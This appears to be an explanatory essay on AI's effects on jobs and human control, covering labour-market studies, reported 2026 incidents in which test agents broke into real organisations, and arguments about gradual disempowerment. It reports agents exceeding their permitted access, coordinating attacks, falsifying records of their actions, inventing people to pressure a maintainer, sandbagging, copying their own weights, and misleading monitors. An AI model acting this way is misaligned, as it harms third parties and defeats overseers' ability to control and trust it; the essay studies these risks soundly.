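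These results are compatible. A graduate who wanted to be a software developer and now works in a café counts as employed, even though she has lost the option she cared about, so unemployment is a poor measure of this harm to agency. Fairlie and Wu's result is still good evidence against the more alarming claim that AI is leaving large numbers of graduates without work.

California has started to track AI-related job loss through unemployment benefit claims. In the *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in claims up to May 2026. But claims had risen and remained high among college-educated workers in exposed occupations, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries. By September, the three-month average of claims from highly exposed occupations had fallen by 4% or 9%, depending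 on the measure of exposure. Claims would largely not capture the effect that the payroll data show, because people who have never had a job generally can't claim.

In an update on 14 October, Yale's Budget Lab again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*. The evidence up to autumn 2026 still shows no clear effect of AI on total employment. The gap for young workers in the payroll data has widened, but researchers have become more doubtful about how much of it AI explains.

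### Other explanations for the fall in junior hiring

AI doesn't explain the start of the decline very well. The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers that found hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall between those dates. Higher rates make it more expensive for firms to expand, and the easiest way for a firm to slow its growth is to hire fewer people.

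When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added controls for such influences, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024, when AI was far more capable and more firms were using it. The gap has also kept widening since interest rates peaked. Interest rates may well explain much of the early fall, but they are a less convincing explanation for what has happened since.

Some technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic and then cut back, which could have hurt young developers in particular. But the relative position of young people in exposed occupations had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, so the later fall took it below that level. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations.

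Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Beginners learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which makes them less attractive to employers, and many jobs exposed to AI are also easy to do from home. SIEPR cites evidence that hiring in such jobs shifted towards experienced people after the pandemic. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduate unemployment in summer 2026 was linked to how easily people could do an occupation remotely. The payroll gap persists after adjustment for remote work, but an inaccurate measure of remote work would make that adjustment unreliable.

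The pattern may not be unusual either. Meng and Chen applied their method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, and found relative declines among young workers of about 15% and 18%, which are close to the recent 16% but can't have been caused by language models. In both earlier periods, however, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers too, whereas this time older workers' employment there seems to have held steady or risen slightly.

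Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their payroll results also have weaknesses. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI, and the decline is larger in their sample than in national surveys. After they improved their data processing, the estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring became more dependent on the choice of statistical model. They present the figures as early warning signs, not as estimates of AI's effect.

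The best test would be whether firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring more than firms that didn't. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same fall in early-career employment in exposed occupations, but it was no larger in workplaces that adopted chatbots. In the United States, Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that adopters did slow junior hiring. They identified adopters from job advertisements mentioning AI skills, which could miss firms whose staff simply use a chatbot.

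The two countries may really differ, or the American adopters may have been using AI more intensively. Firms might also be hiring fewer juniors because they expect AI to do the work soon, in which case AI would be part of the cause even at firms that hadn't adopted it. AI has probably contributed to the weakness in junior hiring since about 2024, but nobody can yet say with confidence how much.

Company announcements are weak evidence of how many jobs AI has displaced. More firms now cite AI when they lay people off, but economists and some technology executives suspect that many are correcting earlier over-hiring or freeing up money to invest in AI. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5% of American firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and SIEPR notes that as many of these had gained staff as had lost them.

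### Forecasts and the assumption that divides them

In 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by less than 0.7% in total over ten years. His forecast implies a far smaller change to the economy than Amodei's, though both could be right, because AI could replace many workers while being only slightly cheaper than they were.

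Other company leaders disagree with Amodei. Fairlie and Wu report that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense", and that OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI has replaced fewer workers so far than he had expected. All three have a commercial interest in how people see AI, so their forecasts need independent support. Concern extends beyond the industry. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, sixteen Nobel laureates joined other economists and AI researchers in July 2026 to call for preparation for AI's economic effects.

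Bengio and colleagues trace much of the disagreement among economists to their assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all economically valuable tasks more cheaply than people. If it won't, the past is a reasonable guide. Earlier waves of automation caused hardship for the workers they displaced, but people moved into other work, and in the long run many of them earned more. The main problem would then be helping people through the change, and retraining, the usual proposal, has had mixed results in studies.

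If AI does become cheaper at nearly everything, the productivity effect could stop protecting workers. If the agency's software improved until each translator could finish 100 documents a week, ten times the original number, the formula above with an elasticity of 1.45 would give about 280 jobs, up from 100. But if the software then learned to do the last task too, the number would fall to zero. Demand would probably not keep growing that fast in practice, because customers have only so much to translate. Still, the example shows why we can't use rising employment today to predict what will happen if AI learns to do the whole job.

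The displaced translators and everyone else could look for other work, but new tasks would help only if people did them more cheaply than AI. People might still find jobs, but the cost of AI would limit what they could earn. If a system can do an hour of a translator's work for $2, an employer has little reason to pay a person more than that, unless customers want a human or the law requires one. Even if everyone had a job, wages that low would give people very little control over their lives.

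Economists who expect smaller effects can reply that this point may be a long way off. Firms take years to reorganise around a new technology, and only about 20% of American firms used AI in mid-2026, according to the Census Bureau, although those firms employ more than 20% of workers. Much work is also physical, or depends on trust between people. These are good reasons to expect slower change, which would give governments more time to respond, but they don't show that AI will always leave enough well-paid work for people.

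The objection about the retired teacher would then apply to most adults. If AI did nearly all the work, the economy could produce enough for everyone to live as she does. But the income would go first to whoever owned the AI systems, and other people would have her kind of freedom only if they had a secure claim to a share of that income.

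## What current evidence shows about loss of control

In active loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control, whereas manipulation, dependence and job displacement can all happen while systems do what their owners want. Until 2026, most evidence on whether AI systems might undermine human control came from artificial experiments. That summer, companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into the computer systems of real organisations during tests.

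### Capability, propensity and opportunity

According to Bengio and colleagues, active loss of control requires an AI system to have certain capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and the opportunity to do so. Similarly, a bookkeeper can steal from her firm for years only if she knows how to hide it, is willing to do it, and has access to the accounts.

The capabilities an AI system would need to escape human control include hiding its actions from monitoring, carrying out long plans without help, and continuing to run when people try to stop it, perhaps by copying itself to other computers. Experts don't agree on exactly which combination would be enough. A system would also have to use several of these abilities together, over a long period and in the real world, which is much harder than showing each one once in a laboratory.

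Propensity is how readily an AI system behaves harmfully when it is able to. Opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what its operator allows it to do. An agent that can run code on a power company's network has far more opportunity than one that drafts emails for a person to send.

Loss of control requires all of these conditions at once, so people could prevent it by removing any one. But capability and opportunity tend to increase together, because a more capable agent is more useful, which gives its operator a reason to let it do more. Competition can also discourage companies from paying for safeguards.

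### The judgement in February 2026

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems showed early signs of capabilities relevant to loss of control, but not at levels that would enable it. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. On longer tasks they lost track of their progress or failed to adapt to obstacles. In one laboratory study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

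The evidence on models' propensity to misbehave came largely from experiments that encouraged misbehaviour. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about it. Other models scored lower on capability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions.

In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed whether the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this robustness to increase substantially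 within months.

METR saw the models' raw reasoning and much other private information. However, each company could withdraw without explanation and remove private details. METR also admits it held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack, so it had switched off the filters that normally block such activity. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, but the models found a way out. Most of the agents ran on an internal research prototype, which OpenAI has since deactivated, and a smaller number ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

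*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour.

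Most of the agents that first looked for a way to cheat had a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. They expected an automated scorer to check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had initially said the agents wanted the test solutions.

The agents cooperated to a surprising degree. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and some ran experiments for the group even though doing so risked making them fail their own tasks. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack soon took part. Wijk and colleagues say the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the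 transcripts the investigators examined. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people.

The investigation covered only a short period and did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. In a shorter summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

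### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic and the outside firm that built the tests had mistakenly left an internet connection open, although Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

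ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes three cases in which Anthropic's models affected real systems during testing. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The headline says the models "escaped", but Anthropic says none of them deliberately tried to get out.

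Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It partly withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment published on 9 September (Anthropic, 2026). By then it had found a fourth incident, from January, and had searched about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as severe.

Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased. They tended to explain away signs that they were on the real internet, which allowed them to continue with the task. Anthropic also calls their behaviour reckless and says the company relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its own beliefs.

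In one experiment, researchers restarted the models from points in the original runs after changing the information they were given. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was far more sensitive to whether it had permission, and clues that nobody had authorised the attack made it significantly less likely to go ahead. The internal model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

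The original search found this behavior in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic also built a simulated test whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In that test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The low rate in the original search therefore probably reflects how seldom Claude had both a route to outside systems and a reason to use it, so it doesn't show how often Claude behaves this way when it has both.

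### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off their developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs. The table shows AISI's published totals for each model.

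| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

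The 8% is not the chance that an agent will misbehave. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, which left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions. It is also uncertain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

### Faults in the tests or early warnings

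One explanation is that the tests were badly set up. The companies and AISI asked agents to hack, switched off the usual filters, and in many cases gave the agents impossible tasks or a connection that should have been closed. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner built all four of Anthropic's faulty tests, and argues that the problem lies with test suppliers rather than with four separate models. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task, and OpenAI says in its technical report that its product safeguards would have flagged the Hugging Face attack as unsafe.

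If this explanation is right, incidents should become rare once testers control internet access, watch runs as they happen and check that every task has a permitted solution, and they should stay rare as models become more capable. They should also be very rare in ordinary use, where the filters are on. So far, AISI reports no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

The other explanation is that these are early instances of a behavior researchers had long predicted, in which a system may deceive people or break rules because doing so helps it achieve its goal. The security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI's agents were not instructed to deceive anyone, and in some runs they acted this way even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

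Some evidence also comes from work unrelated to hacking. In a business test, Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 engaged in price-fixing and found reasons to justify it, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Anthropic treats this as a milder form of the misalignment it found in the break-ins.

On this view, repairing the tests will remove some opportunities for this behaviour but not the propensity for it. We should then expect similar behaviour even where the set-up has no mistakes, including among the agents that AI companies use for their own research. More capable agents should also be able to keep it up for longer and hide it better. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe, and the company thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

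Each explanation seems to account for part of what happened. Faulty set-ups gave most of the agents the opportunity but not permission, and they don't explain why so many agents went ahead after recording doubts about whether they should. The propensity therefore looks real, but narrower than in many takeover scenarios. The agents recklessly pursued tasks that people had given them, and there is little sign that they wanted power or survival for its own sake.

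The claim that people caught these incidents in time also needs some qualification. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the unauthorised behaviour had begun three days earlier. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Anthropic found its January incident in August. When it reported the first three incidents, the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

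Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably detect the behaviour seen in these incidents. But another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

The most informative evidence would come from testing agents with solvable tasks, explicit limits and the normal safeguards. If unauthorised actions almost disappeared under those conditions, the case that the test set-up caused them would be much stronger. The fall from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulated test is mildly encouraging, but the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their behaviour on the real internet could be better or worse.

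### What remains hypothetical

The incidents of 2026 make parts of the February assessment look dated. Anthropic's agents worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run involved, and OpenAI's agents carried out a joint project over several days. Duration alone doesn't prove competence, but these agents got into real systems, so extended autonomous operation has already happened.

Whether anyone lost control depends on the definition. For several days, OpenAI did not effectively direct hundreds of its own agents, which would arguably meet the lower bar in the EU's Code of Practice. In the scheme that grades events by severity and how hard they are to interrupt, the Hugging Face attack probably counts as a bounded loss of control, since it was serious but people could stop it. The attack falls well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly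 or impossible.

For incidents like these to lead to a lasting loss of control, agents would have to keep running after people had discovered them and were trying to shut them down. They would also need computing power that their developer didn't control, and would have to withstand a joint response from companies, security agencies and governments. AISI terminated all its runs within an hour of the alert, and Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems. Anthropic reports that none of the models in its first three incidents copied itself elsewhere.

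AI systems that do AI research might speed up the development of the missing capabilities, which could leave less time to prepare. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

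An unrecoverable loss of control therefore remains hypothetical, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The incidents show that agents can cause real damage while pursuing an ordinary task, but provide little evidence about whether more capable agents would resist a determined effort to stop them.

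## How present harms could weaken human control of AI

Stopping a more capable agent would depend partly on people noticing what it is doing, which is harder if they have stopped checking AI's work. They would also need enough power to make a company or a government act, and displacement could reduce that power. Finally, they would have to want to act, and AI might persuade them not to.

Some researchers therefore think that harms to autonomy and loss of control are stages of one process. If they are right, much of the dispute over priorities disappears, because reducing today's harms would also help prevent loss of control. But their argument depends on several causal steps, some with much stronger evidence than others. A step is *shown* if experiments or records demonstrate it in at least some settings, *plausible* if it has a clear mechanism and some indirect evidence, and *conjectured*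 if it rests mainly on argument.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. In the *decisive* form, the catastrophe is a single abrupt event. The standard example is a superintelligence told to make paperclips, which takes over computers, factories and power stations so that it can make more, and becomes harder to stop with each gain. In the *accumulative* form, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

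Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative form with an imagined world in 2040. In it, manipulation and false information have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and basic income schemes have fallen short. Surveillance has made people distrust institutions. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents, markets crash, and countries are too divided to respond together.

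Manipulation and job loss both contribute to this catastrophe, but no AI system takes control from people, so it isn't clearly a loss of control. The scenario shows that such a sequence is conceivable, but doesn't show how likely it is. One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered.

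### Reliance and the quality of oversight

The first way in which present harms might lead to loss of control is through the people who check AI's work:

1. People who rely on AI check it less and may lose skill. *Shown in some settings.*
2. Reviewers therefore catch a smaller share of AI's errors over time. *Plausible.*
3. Organisations meanwhile let AI make more decisions. *Plausible.*
4. People can no longer correct AI in important institutions. *Conjectured.*

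The evidence for lasting loss of skill is mixed. After months of using AI, doctors in Poland found fewer growths when they worked without it, but doctors in Norway did not. There is better evidence that people don't check automated systems enough. Bengio and colleagues report in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that people using older automated systems, in aviation for example, overlooked problems the system failed to flag and followed its wrong advice. The size of this effect seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. The studies described so far don't track over several years whether people who oversee AI come to catch fewer errors.

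*Superintelligence Strategy* explains why organisations might give AI more authority. They first use it for emails and administrative tasks. Once AI sets the pace of the work, people can't keep up without more AI, so they hand over more important decisions too.

These steps could combine. Suppose a benefits office lets an AI system decide claims and has staff review every decision.

| Invented case | Claims decided by AI | AI's error rate | Errors | Share that staff catch | Errors missed | Missed per 1,000 claims |
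|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 80% | 100 | 10 |
| Year 5, staff keep their skill | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 80% | 200 | 4 |
| Year 5, staff lose skill | 50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 40% | 600 | 12 |
| Year 5, staff lose skill but AI is much better | 50,000 | 0.5% | 250 | 40% | 150 | 3 |

The share of claims with an uncorrected error is e(1 − d), where e is the AI system's error rate and d is the share of errors that staff catch. If staff lose skill and d falls from 80% to 40%, the share of errors they miss triples, from 20% to 60%. Claimants are then better off than in the first year only if the AI system's error rate has fallen by more than two thirds. If it has fallen only to 2%, they are more likely to suffer an uncorrected error, even though the system has improved. A fall to 0.5% would leave them better off.

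AI could well improve that much, so this is a good reply about ordinary mistakes. It is weaker for a misaligned system, whose failures might be rare, hidden and all in the same direction. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack, for example, looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. Staff who see only one error in 200 claims also get little practice at recognising errors.

The effect on human control also depends on who loses the skill. The people best placed to stop a rogue agent are mostly engineers and security staff, and a decline in students' math skills doesn't make those workers worse at stopping one. A more relevant worry is that engineers will come to depend on AI to write and check their code. Students who built a website with an AI agent understood their own code less well, which is a small sign that this could happen.

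### Displacement and the loss of leverage

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose influence over its future without any AI system seizing power. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures broadly serve people, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

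Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to labour for over a century. Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what people want because people have the money to buy it. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

If AI took over most of this work, the argument continues, people would lose much of their leverage:

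1. AI replaces most human work. *Conjectured.*
2. Workers, consumers and voters lose leverage over institutions. *Plausible.*
3. Companies, governments and culture serve people less well. *Conjectured.*
4. Losses in each area deepen the others, until people can't reverse them. *Conjectured.*

The employment data are far from supporting the first step, because they show no clear effect on total employment so far. But some workers could lose bargaining power long before total employment falls, as vacancies in their field become scarce.

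For the second step, Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", whose governments live mainly off revenue such as oil. These governments need less tax from their citizens and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal. A government that taxed mainly AI profits and used AI for policing might be in a similar position. Oil doesn't always have this effect, though. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive without depending much on taxing workers.

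Voters would also still have their votes, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that elections could continue while losing much of their meaning. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them, and citizens might not understand the result. A government with AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. These things could happen, but a government would have to choose many of them, and voters could object while they still had influence.

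The later steps depend heavily on competition. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a country that insists on it may fall behind its rivals. Companies can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI could also change culture. Until now, an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human followers.

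In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what governments do. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

If the state taxed AI and redistributed the money, this would replace people's wages but not the leverage their work gave them. People would become dependent on the state just when it needed them less. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because protecting people's economic interests would then depend on the state continuing to serve them.

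Concern about concentrated power was common in the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues. The panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI-driven concentration of power and unequal benefits by 2030 at 18%, or 11% if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. Some experts thought this risk would persist because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it. But these figures cover harm from any such concentration, including a few people using AI to dominate everyone else, so they are not estimates of gradual disempowerment.

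### Human allies for AI

Attachment and persuasion could weaken control in a different way, by giving AI systems human supporters. People might defend a chatbot because they love it, because it has persuaded them or because their income depends on it. The steps are:

1. AI changes people's opinions, and some people become attached to it. *Shown.*
2. Some of these people oppose restrictions on AI. *Plausible.*
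3. Their opposition blocks restrictions that would have kept AI under control. *Conjectured.*

Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI can supply affection and patience that many people can't easily get from others, and that some people are already trying to reduce the stigma against relationships with AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) suggests that attachment could lead people to advocate publicly for AI systems. People who work for AI companies, or whose jobs depend on them, might join these advocates in a bloc of "AI-loyalists".

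Children may become attached especially easily. Jedlička describes a study in which children bonded strongly within days with robots that couldn't speak, and treated them as a source of security while separated from their mothers. Users of companion apps have also grieved when a company changed or closed their companion. Neither case shows that attachment would lead people to campaign against a law.

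Attachment could also produce the opposite reaction. According to reactance theory in psychology, people who feel something threatens their freedom are motivated to win it back. A teenager whose AI tutor nags him and reports to his parents might grow up wanting stricter limits on AI. Jedlička therefore expects both supporters and opponents, but does not measure which group would be larger.

An AI system might instead recruit allies on purpose. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent invented several people to press a software maintainer to accept harmful code. The maintainer refused. The agent was trying to complete a task, not to build political support, but the case shows that an agent may try to overcome human resistance by deceiving people.

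The persuasion experiments suggest that such influence would be strongest when users bring up the issue themselves. Covert argument had little effect over eight weeks, partly because the chatbot rarely raised the subject, but the chatbot would not need to raise it if users asked what to think of a bill restricting chatbots. A legislature might still pass the bill, and AI companies can already pay human lobbyists to oppose it. The third step would matter most if there were enough of these new supporters to change the result.

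### From individual to social disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues suggest a more direct connection between harm to individuals and gradual disempowerment. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI systems that work alone. The people on these teams may be situationally disempowered, for example because they approve text that doesn't express their values. If the teams are still faster or cheaper than people working without AI, they will win the work, and less of what shapes the economy and culture will reflect human values.

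Political speeches are a possible example, since Sharma and colleagues note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write theirs. A politician loses nothing if she edits a draft until it says what she believes. If she is too busy to do so, her speech may reflect the model's priorities, and politicians who write their own speeches may struggle to produce as many. No single speech does much harm, but when hundreds of politicians deliver unedited drafts from the same few models, the effect on public debate could be considerable.

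They also think individual harms compound. If a chatbot convinces someone of something false and she leaves her partner because of it, she makes her next decisions in a life shaped by that mistake. After several such decisions, her circumstances may fit her values much less well, and she may not know why.

Their study of Claude conversations doesn't test the connection to society, because they examined one conversation at a time. They also state that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. Situational disempowerment concerns how well people judge and act within their circumstances, whereas gradual disempowerment reduces the options those circumstances give them. For example, a translator can have accurate beliefs and act on her own values while losing her job and her influence. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also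 worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, so their work here is not independent support for that hypothesis.

### Missing measurements

The effects on whole societies are the least certain part of these arguments. Bengio and colleagues write that weaker decision-making could impair oversight of AI in critical sectors, and that many individual harms could add up until they cross a threshold. They call these possibilities "highly speculative" and say researchers lack methods to detect or measure them.

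A long chain of events can also seem more likely than it is. Suppose each of four steps has a 70% chance of happening if the previous one does. The chance of the whole chain is then only 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). These figures are invented, and the same outcome might come about by another route, but they show how a chain can be unlikely even when each step is plausible.

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from that of labour and other capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. They admit that it is hard to say how well a society serves its members without an external standard. A rise in AI's share of decisions could also mean either that people had lost influence or that they had sensibly delegated routine work. It would be more informative to test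 whether people can still overrule AI and whether institutions change course when they do.

### How institutions might adapt

Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit describe feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People organise when a technology threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

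Jedlička doubts that every society would follow the same path to disempowerment, because countries differ. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over its companies.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that the economies that hand over the most control might become the most powerful, so resistance in one country would not be enough. Past revolts also give only limited reason for optimism. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of the machine-breakers was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order.

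Timing may matter most. Workers and voters still have a lot of leverage, so institutions are more likely to adapt if people press them before AI has replaced most of the work. The objection makes a smooth loss of human power look less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Jedlička expects serious conflict, possibly set off by the expectation of superintelligence before anyone has built it.

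### Takeover without these steps

A sudden takeover would need none of these steps. A sufficiently capable AI system might copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control and resist shutdown, even if the public had lost no skills, jobs or friends. The Hugging Face attack happened at a company that still employed many skilled engineers. Jedlička also accepts that takeover attempts could occur regardless of what was happening in society.

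Fixing present harms might therefore do little to prevent active loss of control. It could help people respond, but only if the AI system can still be stopped. For example, a hospital whose staff can work without AI could keep treating patients while engineers shut down a compromised system, which would make it easier for a government to order the shutdown.

The claim that the two concerns are one process is most convincing for passive loss of control, which is defined partly by dependence. For active loss of control, present harms are at most a contributing cause. These harms could also occur without active loss of control, since manipulation, dependence and mass unemployment are possible even if every AI system obeys its owner.

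### Measures that help with both concerns

Some measures would reduce harms to autonomy and also make loss of control less likely, while others would help with only one.

| Measure | Effect on harms to autonomy | Effect on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Train and test models so that they don't deceive or manipulate | Reduces manipulation and false beliefs | Makes hidden misbehaviour less likely |
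| Give human reviewers practice, time and responsibility | Protects their competence | Keeps oversight real, mainly against passive loss |
| Give outside researchers access to usage data and incident reports | Shows which users suffer harm | Shows early signs of dangerous behaviour |
| Stop companion apps from pressing users to stay | Reduces manipulation and dependence | Little effect |
| Support the incomes of displaced workers | Protects some of their agency | Little effect on active loss |
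| Isolate test environments and secure models against theft or escape | Little effect | Makes active loss less likely |

Work on deception is probably the best candidate for addressing both present harms and loss of control. A model that misleads a user about a loan and one that misleads its developer about a test may need different remedies, but researchers can use some of the same methods to detect both. Saeri and colleagues note that changes to a model can reduce many risks at once, because a single model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. Richards and colleagues also recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation by AI, much as employers train staff to recognise fraudulent emails. That training should help against today's scams, but it might not work against a much more persuasive system.

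Human review helps only if the reviewers can do the job. A law that requires a person to approve every important decision achieves little if that person has twenty seconds for each. Making reviewers accountable for mistakes may help, but it would be unfair to blame them without giving them enough time and training. Bengio and colleagues add that people often delegate to AI because it is convenient, so forcing them to work without it gives up some of its benefit.

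Laboratory safeguards can't do much about displacement. *Gradual Disempowerment* and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) both treat it as a problem for society as a whole. In the second paper's model of gradual loss of control, AI takes over paid work until people can't afford basic necessities. Much of the response therefore has to come after companies have built the systems, by managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kasirzadeh similarly proposes central oversight of the most advanced systems to address decisive risks, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors for accumulative risks, much as financial regulators monitor risks that spread between banks.

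Some measures that help with one concern worsen the other. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent people's interests in decisions too fast or complex for them to follow. Such delegates could preserve people's influence, but people would depend on AI to identify and state their interests, and might lose practice at doing so themselves.

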